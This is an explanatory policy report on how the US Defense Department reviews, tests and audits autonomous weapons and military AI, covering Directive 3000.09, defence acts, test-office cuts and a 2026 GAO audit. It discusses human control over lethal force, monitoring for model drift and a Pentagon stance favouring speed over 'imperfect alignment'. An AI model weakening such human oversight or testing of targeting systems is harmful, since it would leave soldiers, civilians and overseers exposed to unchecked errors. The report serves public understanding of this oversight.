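The directive's central standard is that weapons must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence policy act, quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, which advises legislators. She explains that the standard calls for "broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where, and why" to use a weapon. It does not require someone to steer the weapon or approve each strike. For example, a commander could study an area, decide to send an autonomous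 weapon there and then let it operate alone.

The Pentagon's own statements can obscure this. In June 2026, an official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities, which many people would take to mean that a human approves every attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the policy did not require a human in the loop and never used the phrase. The 2023 text does not use it either. The official's statement is accurate only if activating a weapon counts as being in the loop.

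A flexible standard can cover both a ship's gun that must fire within seconds and a drone that searches for an hour. It is also hard to enforce, because reviewers can understand the rule correctly and still disagree about what is appropriate. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The requirements for limits on time and area, understandable controls and a way to deactivate the weapon partly define it, but they do not establish how long a commander's judgment about an area remains valid after the weapon has left.

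### How a software update can trigger review

Suppose the Army buys a small attack drone. An operator watches its video feed, marks a particular truck and orders an attack. The drone follows the truck and hits it even if the radio link fails. Because a person selected the target, the drone is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. The Army still has to test it, review its legality and document the exemption.

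A year later, the manufacturer offers a software update that lets the operator draw a box on a map, choose "mobile missile launchers" from a menu and send the drone to search the box for an hour. The drone attacks the first launcher it recognises. The airframe and warhead are unchanged, but the drone now selects its own target from a general class, so it is an autonomous weapon and needs both senior approvals. The defensive exemptions do not apply because it is attacking launchers rather than protecting a base or vehicle.

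At the first review, the officials would ask whether the drone reliably stays inside the box, what it does when the hour runs out, and how it avoids confusing a launcher with a crane lorry. Before fielding, they would need test results, including results from tests in which a mock enemy used decoys and jamming.

The Army might hope to avoid the approval requirement by installing the update but ordering units to leave the new mode switched off. The directive's main text seems to rule out an exemption in that case, because it exempts semi-autonomous weapons only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. Its flow chart uses a looser test, whether the weapon is "only intended to be used" as a semi-autonomous one, which a programme manager could cite to argue for an exemption. Regional commanders would still have to make sure that nobody used the autonomous mode without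 approval.

Whether an autonomous weapon needs senior review depends as much on its mission as on its software. If the Army used the same recognition technology in a drone that rammed incoming attack drones above a staffed base, and a supervisor could stop it, the weapon would be autonomous but exempt from this review. Sending the same drone to find the people who launched the attack would require review.

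### Legal review of new weapons

Lawyers must examine a weapon whether or not it needs senior review. The best-known international rule on these legal reviews is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. When a state that has joined the treaty studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 lets each state choose its own method and does not require states to publish the results.

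The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so it has no treaty obligation under Article 36. Pentagon policy imposes a similar duty through Directive 3000.09, which requires the military services to ensure that lawyers review any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon a service plans to buy or modify. The lawyers check it against all applicable law, especially the law of war. The Pentagon's general counsel coordinates on the legal review of weapons that also need senior approval.

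Lawyers generally ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. They can answer these questions for a rifle without knowing much about the soldier who will fire it. With the updated drone, the software does part of the soldier's job of telling military targets from civilian objects, so a lawyer needs to know how often the software mistakes a crane lorry for a launcher, and in what surroundings. An error rate that is tolerable in an empty desert could make the drone unlawful to use in a town, so the lawyer might approve it only for certain places. The commander still has to judge whether each attack is lawful.

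### Software that changes after approval

A one-time review suits a shell that will be the same in ten years, but a manufacturer may retrain a drone's recognition model every month, for example to deal with new camouflage. The retrained model could be more accurate overall but worse at recognising one type of civilian vehicle.

The directive requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved, so that the weapon falls outside the earlier approval. It does not explain how to measure a substantial difference. A weapon could also become considerably riskier through a series of small updates, none of which looked large enough to reopen the review. For example, if each monthly update had a hypothetical 3% chance of introducing a serious error that testers missed, the chance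 of at least one such error in a year would be about 31% (1 − 0.97¹²).

A weapon that kept learning during operations would be even harder to review, because there would be no separate update to inspect. Two drones that were identical when lawyers approved them might behave differently after a month in different regions. The Pentagon could prevent this by freezing the software before each mission, or it could approve a range of permitted behaviour and disable any drone that strayed outside it. The directive does not specifically address learning in the field.

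The main safeguard is retesting. After a weapon's first operational tests, testers must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features, and a major change in how the software moves between operating states may require a new test of the whole system. The military service that owns the weapon must monitor whether changes in the weapon's design or operating environment call for more testing. Engineers must be able to reprogram the weapon quickly, which helps them correct faults but makes frequent changes more likely.

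These checks could catch many bad updates. But after a retest, the weapon goes back to the three senior officials only if someone decides that the change is substantial, and the people best placed to notice such a change usually work for the service that wants to keep using the weapon. New legal reviews depend less on that judgment, because the directive requires them for modifications in general.

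### Reports to Congress

Congress has used successive National Defense Authorization Acts (NDAAs), the annual defence policy laws, to learn more about the review. Basumallik and colleagues describe three duties that it has imposed:

- **2024 act:** the Pentagon must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and explain why it made the change.
- **2025 act:** it must report to them every year until the end of 2029 on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver.
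- **2026 act, section 1061:** it must notify them in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last.

The notice under section 1061 must be unclassified, although the Pentagon can add a classified annex. An unclassified notice makes it easier for legislators to discuss a waiver with outside experts. But the act does not let Congress stop a waiver before it takes effect, and forces could use the weapon for weeks before the committees heard about it.

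Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the Pentagon need not notify Congress again if a waiver lasts longer than expected, and that older waivers might not appear in the annual reports. They suggest requiring a notice for each extension and regular updates on waivers without an end date. These changes would not cover a weapon that a programme had wrongly classified as semi-autonomous, because it would have neither an approval nor a waiver to report. The committees would need to ask about exemptions as well.

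### How many weapons officials have reviewed

Very little is public about how often the review takes place. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that the directive, then seven years old, had not yet required any weapon to undergo senior review. No later public count is known, and DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the process.

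The review may have been useful despite the 2019 figure. Few weapons may have been ready for formal development, and many of those in service were semi-autonomous or defensive. The prospect of review may also have led engineers to keep a human in charge of target selection, which critics of autonomous weapons would welcome. But the figure could also be the result of programmes interpreting the exemptions too broadly. A count of exemption decisions, with the reason for each, would help distinguish these explanations. The annual reports to Congress should at least contain newer information about approvals.

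### The update ordered in 2026

In NSPM-11, the White House gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews afterwards. The update was due on 3 September 2026, the same day as the new governance policy, and as of early December there is no known public copy or announcement of either. The public therefore cannot tell whether the exemptions, approvals or waiver have changed. If the Pentagon did revise the directive, the 2024 act required it to brief the defence committees within 30 days, so some legislators may know more.

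Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the timetable a week after Trump signed the memorandum. In a letter obtained by DefenseScoop, he warned that weaker reviews could cause friendly fire and civilian deaths, and could lead allies to restrict American access to bases and airspace. He added that enemies might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to provoke such an incident. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon's new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm, and requested answers by 26 June.

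Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deployed, and that the drafters of the 2023 version had made it adaptable to new technology. Commanders have strong reasons to reject weapons that might hit their own troops, but weaker reasons when the likely victims are foreign civilians, so reliability alone does not address all of Gallego's concerns.

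### Attempts to write the review into law

Five days after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 NDAA that would make the existing review a legal requirement. The secretary of defense could then no longer abolish the review by issuing a new directive. The Arms Control Association reports that the Republican majority accepted language that largely followed a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

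The draft kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and listed features that weapons must have. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if something failed. The weapon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, which would help investigators reconstruct a mistaken strike. The draft also set testing criteria, created a repository for incidents and banned using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Alongside these limits, it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

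NOTUS noted that the draft did not spell out what human judgment would look like. The list of features only partly fills this gap, because it would ensure that an operator could stop the updated drone but does not establish when the operator should be watching.

The draft included large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, both Democrats. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's provision as an effort to keep human authority over lethal force. Senator Adam Schiff, another Democrat, introduced a separate proposal, but the Arms Control Association does not list it among the draft's sources. The association found the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals. The committee left out Senator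 Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons.

The House draft was less demanding than the Senate's. It gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy and required procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. Basumallik and colleagues noted that the Senate draft did not directly address the directive's waiver. A directive cannot override a statute, so the deputy secretary might lose the power to waive the review unless Congress provided for a waiver.

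Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that new inventions could overtake a policy within six months. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that the provisions could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit them and keep the law current. However, a deadlocked Congress might let the protections lapse. Horowitz was relaxed about the directive's update but thought a law establishing that humans make decisions about the use of force would be useful.

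The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). The committee's leaders released negotiated text on 8 December. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had both released versions that day.

It is not yet confirmed whether the Senate's review provisions, including Kelly's, survived the negotiations. The procurement and research titles of the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) have sections on autonomous defences against small drones and on the autonomy of uncrewed ships, but neither title has a section named for the review of autonomous weapons. This is weak evidence that negotiators dropped the provisions, because such provisions often appear later in a defence act, as section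 1061 did in the 2026 one. On 8 December the bill was not yet law, so the review still depended on the Pentagon's own directive.

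## Testing and model assessment inside the Pentagon

The three officials who approve autonomous weapons rely on tests done by others, and they never review most military AI. Whether or not they review a system, the evidence that it works comes mainly from the Pentagon's own testers and from suppliers.

### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing happens while engineers are designing and building a system. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes it as a check on components, software integration, and compliance with technical specifications and the contract. Operational testing shows whether ordinary troops can do their job with the system in realistic conditions.

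For the attack drone that searches a box on a map for missile launchers, developmental testers would count how many launchers the software recognises in labelled images and check that the drone stays inside the box. A drone that passed every developmental test could still fail operational testing, in which testers would give it to an ordinary unit, hide launchers among lorries, jam the radio, and watch whether the soldiers draw sensible boxes and notice mistakes.

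The military services do most operational testing themselves. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official who reports to the secretary of defense and to Congress, oversees the programmes on a list that the director's office keeps. By law, a major weapon programme cannot move to full production until the director has reported on its operational tests, but a negative report does not stop production. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* quotes William LaPlante, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, who doubted that the Air Force's own testers had "the clout" to get faults fixed. He said the director's annual report drew attention from the press and Congress.

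### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the Army wants a target recogniser that is wrong less than 1% of the time, and testers will pass it only if it identifies *n* objects without a mistake. A recogniser that is wrong exactly 1% of the time would pass with probability 0.99ⁿ. To keep that probability to at most 5%, the testers need *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1. They therefore need 299 error-free trials to claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%.

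A single mistake would raise the requirement to 473 trials. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% would take 2,995 trials without a mistake. Whether a 1% error rate is acceptable depends on how much forces use the system. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude model, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. At that pace, a hypothetical 1% error rate would produce about ten wrong targets a day for human reviewers to catch.

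The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the system will handle. Three hundred frames of the same truck are closer to one trial than to 300. Suppose the recogniser is wrong 1% of the time in desert and 20% in snow, but the testers used only desert images. If a tenth of its missions take place in snow and the rest in desert, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, almost three times the test result. An enemy who discovers the weakness can raise the error rate further by moving launchers into the snow.

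The most recent public figures for Maven come from evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2024. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. No public test shows whether the software has improved in the two years since.

Operators can also behave differently in combat. In 2003, Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The batteries operated largely automatically, and their crews had learned to trust them as a result. A Defense Science Board task force later found that when the system's assumptions failed, the crews had no way to question the sensor data. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Patriot had already undergone decades of testing, so even a long test record does not guarantee safe performance in combat.

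### Why each update weakens the evidence

The 299 trials tested only one version of the model. Most of that evidence probably still applies if the supplier changes only the menus, but the testers cannot assume so if the supplier retrains the recogniser. A quick check of 30 error-free trials after an update would support only the claim that the error rate is below about 9.5%. Repeating the full test after each monthly update would take 3,588 trials a year.

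Testers can rerun a stored set of images automatically, which is fast and cheap. But if the supplier repeatedly adjusts the model to do well on those images, the score may rise without the model improving on other images, so testers need to keep some images secret and add new ones.

Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that testing can no longer be "one and done". Units at war may have no time to send each update to a central test facility, so he suggests that some of their own members could qualify as AI testers. Testing within the unit would be quicker but less independent than testing at a central facility.

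### Cuts to the test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office to cut its civilian staff and drop functions that were redundant or not required by law. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a loss of nearly 100 civilian posts. Kane and Chaudhry put the cut at roughly half the staff, while a news report carried by ArcaMax puts it at 75%. The proportions probably differ because the sources count different groups of workers.

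The office also oversees fewer programmes. On 5 August 2025 the Pentagon told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the office's oversight list had 251 programmes. Two days later, according to Warren's office, the test office removed 94 of them, or 37%. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the test office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 active programmes on one fast-track purchasing route, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that work.

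GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of fast-track and classified programmes. Such a requirement could matter a great deal for AI, because a commercial model that the Pentagon adds to an existing network is unlikely to count as a major weapon programme.

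The 2027 budget request would go further. The Pentagon spent $348.7 million on operational testing in 2025 and received $336.1 million for 2026, but requested $112.4 million for 2027, a cut of two-thirds, according to its *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). The account pays for other test activities as well as the office, so staff numbers might not fall by the same proportion. Congress may also reject the cut. For 2026 it provided about $18 million more than the administration requested, and negotiators voiced concern about the staff cuts. It also barred the Pentagon from eliminating certain cyber teams that support operational tests unless the secretary first gives Congress a certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

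*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, August 2026) reported that the office had removed all public reports from its website. The Pentagon defends the cuts to the office as a way to save money. But the office cannot stop production, so it relies on other people reading its advice, and according to LaPlante, they read it because the report was public.

### The assessments that Congress ordered

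The test office was set up to judge weapons, and Kane and Chaudhry write that it has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. Congress approached the problem separately in the 2026 defence act. The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) orders the Pentagon to create a cross-functional team, meaning one with members from several parts of the department, under its chief digital and AI officer. The team must write a standard framework for assessing AI models, and the department must then apply it. The deadlines are:

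- **1 June 2026:** create the team.
- **1 January 2027:** choose the organisations that will lead on AI in each area of the department's work.
- **1 June 2027:** finish the framework and governance structure.
- **1 January 2028:** assess every major AI system.

The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, documentation and security requirements, and compliance with ethical principles. It must also let the Pentagon reuse assessments by other agencies. The team has to match the level of assessment to the risk of each use case and develop a process for reviewing and approving use cases. Congress set no minimum scores. Basumallik and colleagues find this understandable, but they consider the timetable slow for a field in which new models appear many times a year.

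The timetable is also weak because the act requires only one round of assessments, though a supplier could replace the model in a system soon after its assessment. The team could demand repeat assessments, because the framework must set time periods for validating models.

### A powerful system with 40 users

An AI system is "major" only if it meets three conditions. It must be part of, or materially affect, an information system that is in the top security category or whose compromise would cause serious harm. At least 500 people in the department must use it each year, and it must support military operations, training, planning or the department's other functions. Systems the department uses only for research or testing do not count.

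The act would not require anyone to assess a tool that proposes targets to 40 analysts at one headquarters, even if each analyst approved 25 proposals a day, or 1,000 in total. An error could kill people, and the tool would easily meet the act's conditions on harm and purpose, but it would have fewer than the minimum of 500 users. A chatbot that helps 5,000 clerks with personnel forms would qualify for assessment if a breach of the records system behind it could do serious harm.

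The Pentagon could interpret the rule more broadly. The act does not define "user", so officials might count everyone who receives the tool's target lists. They might also treat the tool as part of a larger platform such as Maven, which had more than 50,000 users by May 2026 (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). An assessment of Maven might then cover the tool, though perhaps only as one feature among many. Officials could equally read the rule narrowly and leave the tool out.

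Limiting full assessments is sensible, since a small team would struggle to assess all the department's use cases. But the number of users is a poor guide to the number of people a system can harm, and it may become a worse one as individuals direct many AI agents at once. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that users of GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, had already deployed more than 60,000 agents. Congress could keep the 500-user test for office software and require an assessment of any system that helps select targets, however few people use it.

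### Whether the new bodies exist

Section 1535 of the same act requires an AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare the Pentagon for AI systems more advanced than today's, including artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at any intellectual task. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are supposed to lead the committee. It must propose a policy for evaluating and governing such systems and study whether people could override them, as DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* explains. Its report is due on 31 January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues note that the committee has no budget or staff of its own and is required to meet only once every three months.

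The Pentagon was supposed to establish the committee by 1 April 2026 and the section 1533 team by 1 June, but it appears to have missed both dates. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of the committee by the end of June, even though Senator Jim Banks had written to Hegseth in March to stress its importance. In August, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the department had created neither the evaluation team nor a governance body that the act required, which appears to be the same committee. Neither is known to have been announced since.

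The Pentagon could have set up one or both without telling the public, though it would still have to brief the defence committees within 30 days of creating the section 1533 team. Because the 30 days run from the completion of each step, the act does not require the department to explain a missed deadline.

The office that should lead the team has also become harder to follow. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department recently renamed the Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office. The new name does not change the duties in section 1533. The office's website now names only Stanley and his deputy, and Pentagon spokespeople declined to confirm who runs Maven.

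### The testing methods ordered in NSPM-11

The White House ordered separate work on testing in June 2026. Section 5(f) of NSPM-11 required the secretary of defense, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence to submit standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. It is not confirmed that they met the deadline. The methods must cover how to keep checking high-security systems after they enter service. Two White House officials must review the methods before publication. There is no publication date, and some of the methods may remain classified.

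NSPM-11 distinguishes reliability, which is performance without failure "under given conditions", from robustness, which includes performance outside the intended conditions. A target recogniser designed for the desert that works there but fails in snow is reliable but not robust, so the new methods should require tests in both environments. The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

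Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon relies on benchmarks from the companies whose products it is judging. Those companies may know their models best, but they also want to sell them. Good testing methods would reduce the department's dependence on suppliers.

### The argument for speed

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy in which Hegseth argues that delay is more dangerous than imperfect AI. He assumes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". Rivals are investing heavily, but the first military to install each model will not necessarily win. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the advantage goes to the military that uses a capability most widely, which takes trained people, computing power and usable data.

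Hegseth adds that commercial models are improving so quickly that forces should not rely on ones that are months old. He wants the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release. Newer models are usually more capable, so waiting usually means using weaker ones. But 30 days leaves little time to find out whether a new model is worse at a task a unit depends on.

Hegseth's argument depends on his claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. He does not estimate either risk, and the balance surely varies between uses, so a single answer for the whole department is hard to defend. The harm from a flawed tool can range from time wasted on travel forms to a family killed by a targeting error. A flawed missile-defence tool might still be worth using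 if the alternative is no defence at all.

Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to faster fielding, along with security approvals, contracting and hiring. He created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements that are not in statute, including the Pentagon's own testing rules. The board cannot waive section 1533 or the law on operational testing of major weapons.

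How much time this saves is disputed. Kane and Chaudhry write that approval to connect a system to a government network can take 12 to 18 months, and that no one in a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers reported a wait of less than six months. If they are right, skipping a few weeks of performance tests would save little time. They propose granting provisional security approval to models that change often, but keeping a separate test of whether each model does its job.

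Instead of long tests, Hegseth expects troops to try AI in the field, report problems within days and receive rapid updates. This should work well for faults that users can see, such as a chatbot citing a nonexistent regulation, but it works badly when a drone operator sees a building destroyed and never learns that the people inside were civilians.

The administration can cite Stanley's statement to Congress that Maven and a related data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign, and had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting from weeks to hours. "The question now is not whether it works", he wrote, but how to extend it to over three million users. His figures measure speed and volume, but do not show how many of the targets were correct.

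Some legislators share the sense of urgency. The House and Senate drafts of the 2027 defence act included provisions on using AI agents quickly and at scale, according to Basumallik and colleagues.

### Whether testing slows adoption

Many critics agree that the Pentagon should adopt AI quickly but argue that skipping tests will slow adoption. Kane and Chaudhry argue that troops bypass systems they do not trust, so a commander will only field a tool that has passed a test the commander trusts. GAO's October 2026 audit also links responsible development to quick and confident adoption. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that an AI system can put operators off by learning unfamiliar tactics, even if the tactics work.

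The Pentagon's figures do not clearly support this reply, though it is plausible. The number of Maven users quadrupled during the Iran campaign, and GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users by May 2026, although there was no recent public evidence of how accurate either was. People may use an untested tool because it is convenient, their commander expects it, or they have seen it work.

Too much trust in a system may be more dangerous than too little. The Patriot crews, for example, did not bypass theirs. Kane and Chaudhry also warn that a model's fluent recommendations, complete with precise coordinates, can make operators too deferential. Testing helps with both problems because it shows people when to rely on a system. A commander who knew that the target recogniser failed in snow could let analysts work quickly in the desert and require a second source in snowy mountains.

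Hegseth is right that slow tests have limited value for software that changes quickly. If a supplier replaces a model every few months, a year-long test would produce a report on a version no longer in use. War on the Rocks (2025) argued that faster fielding requires faster test results. Kane and Chaudhry propose repeating tests on each new version, comparing its accuracy with that of human analysts on classified data, and measuring how carefully operators check its output at wartime speed. They want Congress to pay for this work and to place part of it in universities and federally funded research centres, where the testers would not report to the commanders waiting for the model.

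## The 2026 audit of the Pentagon's responsible AI programme

On 14 October 2026, GAO published an audit of how the Pentagon implements and oversees its guidance on "Responsible AI", the department's name for making AI safe and trustworthy. Senators had asked for the audit two years earlier, in a report accompanying the 2025 defence bill. GAO surveyed and interviewed officials and examined the department's guidance and records, but did not test any AI models.

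### The standards GAO used

The Pentagon itself wrote the criteria for the audit. In February 2020 the secretary of defense adopted five ethical principles, under which military AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In May 2021 the deputy secretary issued a memo with six tenets for putting the principles into practice. The tenets cover governance, troops' trust in AI, development and purchasing, requirements, cooperation with allies and other partners, and the workforce. A 2022 plan divided the tenets into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned each to a part of the department.

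The tenets are more useful to an auditor than a principle such as reliability, which is hard to check. They call for specific measures such as real-time monitoring, and an auditor can ask whether a project has a plan for them.

The tenets have less authority than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that they are in a memo and are "not a department instruction", although the department has signalled that its staff should follow them (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). A project that ignores them may therefore not break any binding rule. The secretary can also redefine the programme. GAO notes that under the January 2026 AI strategy, Responsible AI means using models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. A future audit might count a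 supplier's restriction on targeting as a fault, even if the supplier imposed it for safety.

### One use case from each of ten components

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Each answered questions about one use case. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and GAO updated its summaries of the cases to March 2026.

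The ten cases are less than 3% of the department's 378 reported use cases, and officials told GAO that the real total was probably higher. GAO warned that the results do not show how common any problem is across the department. Even if it had chosen the ten at random, a problem that appeared in four of them could affect from about 12% to 74% of all use cases, at 95% confidence. One answer is also weak evidence about a service as large as the Army, which may run some AI projects carefully and others carelessly.

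The survey answers were 14 months old when GAO published them. They predate the January 2026 strategy and the White House's June memorandum, so they cannot show how either one changed practice. Although the sample is also small, it can still show that a problem exists and what kind of problem it is.

### What the officials reported

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that nine of the ten components had established oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so, and seven had taken steps to establish oversight activities. These figures count formal progress, so they could include a component whose board rarely meets or never rejects anything.

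The answers about individual systems were less encouraging. Four respondents said that no requirement for their use case matched the Responsible AI tenets. The four systems may still have been safe, but requirements determine what a supplier must build and testers must check. If the requirements for a target recogniser cover its speed and range but not monitoring, the supplier has no contractual reason to make it log errors.

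Three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output after deployment, while the other seven said someone would. Czyz told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, which may explain the uncertainty. However, monitoring is easiest to plan at that stage, since engineers can still design the system to keep the necessary records.

Six respondents said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said their teams had not. The six answers may be more reassuring, because almost any system that recognises targets or advises commanders carries some risk in combat. A team that has found none may not have looked hard enough, or may not have reached that stage.

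Two written responses describe obstacles that better intentions would not remove. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the most dangerous AI is likely to run. The Air Force reported that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. An Air Force team could therefore follow every tenet within its control and still not know what data a supplier had used to train its model.

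None of this shows how often the ten systems make mistakes. The respondents were also describing projects they were involved in, and an official who expects continuous monitoring could be wrong. To find out, someone would have to inspect the monitoring records once the system was in service.

### Three staff and a council that stopped meeting

The Responsible AI Division, part of the Pentagon's chief AI office, is supposed to help the rest of the department apply the tenets. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for it, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled only three, as *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported. The components carry out most of the work, so the three staff did not have to review all 378 use cases. But the components need expert help to do this, and officials told GAO that more access to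 it would help them use AI responsibly.

The chief AI office told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it reorganised. In August 2025 the Pentagon had put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of the office, whose chief had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary. In April 2026, four years after the plan, the office's records listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as unfinished.

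The department also has a Responsible AI Working Council, where the components are meant to solve shared problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other work had taken priority, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, four components had problems that they thought the council could have helped with. Joint Staff officials struggled to coordinate work under the 2022 plan, and the Air Force had difficulty learning from other components' practices while it built its own oversight system. The council still has no charter to establish what it does or how often it meets, and Bot Mutiny quotes GAO's warning that it "is at risk of lapsing again".

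Hegseth would probably see another committee as part of the problem. In a January speech he called the Pentagon's "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" unacceptable. Committees can waste time, but the Air Force's experience suggests that losing one can also waste time, because each component has to solve problems that another may already have solved.

GAO recommended that the chief AI office issue a charter for the council and address the division's need for staff. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations by email. It had carried out neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR, though only eight days had passed. The department did not answer NPR's question about when it would act.

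### What a deeper audit would examine

GAO published its AI accountability framework, a general method for auditing AI, in 2021, and several of the questions in the 2026 audit are similar to those in the framework. GAO developed it from interviews, a review of existing research and a forum of 23 experts. Its 31 practices are grouped under governance, data, performance and monitoring. Each practice comes with questions for an auditor to ask and evidence to collect.

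An audit could go much further by examining the monitoring practices. An auditor examining the target recogniser that fails in snow would obtain its monitoring plan, then check whether the plan sets acceptable ranges for data drift and model drift. Data drift means the inputs no longer resemble the training data, as when a unit moves from desert to snow. Model drift means the relationship between the inputs and the correct answers has changed, for example because an enemy has begun to mount missile launchers on ordinary lorries. The auditor would then read the log of updates and corrections and ask the engineers whether each correction had worked.

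In its 2026 survey, GAO asked only whether continuous monitoring would take place. That was reasonable for a review of a whole department, since GAO would have needed far more time and technical staff to examine ten systems in more depth. Some of the systems were also not ready for a closer examination.

The experts at GAO's forum said outside assessors should receive test results, records of updates and a copy of the model or its code. With a copy, GAO could run the recogniser on images the supplier had never seen. The framework does not specify an acceptable error rate because that depends on the use, so auditors would still need the Pentagon to decide how many wrong targets are acceptable.

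### GAO's right to see records

GAO can review a government programme on its own initiative, and it must do so when either house of Congress or a committee with jurisdiction asks. Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, agencies must give GAO the information it requires about their activities and spending. If an agency withholds a record, the comptroller general, who heads GAO, can formally request it, and the agency head has 20 days to respond. GAO can then report a refusal to the president and Congress, and after another 20 days it can sue.

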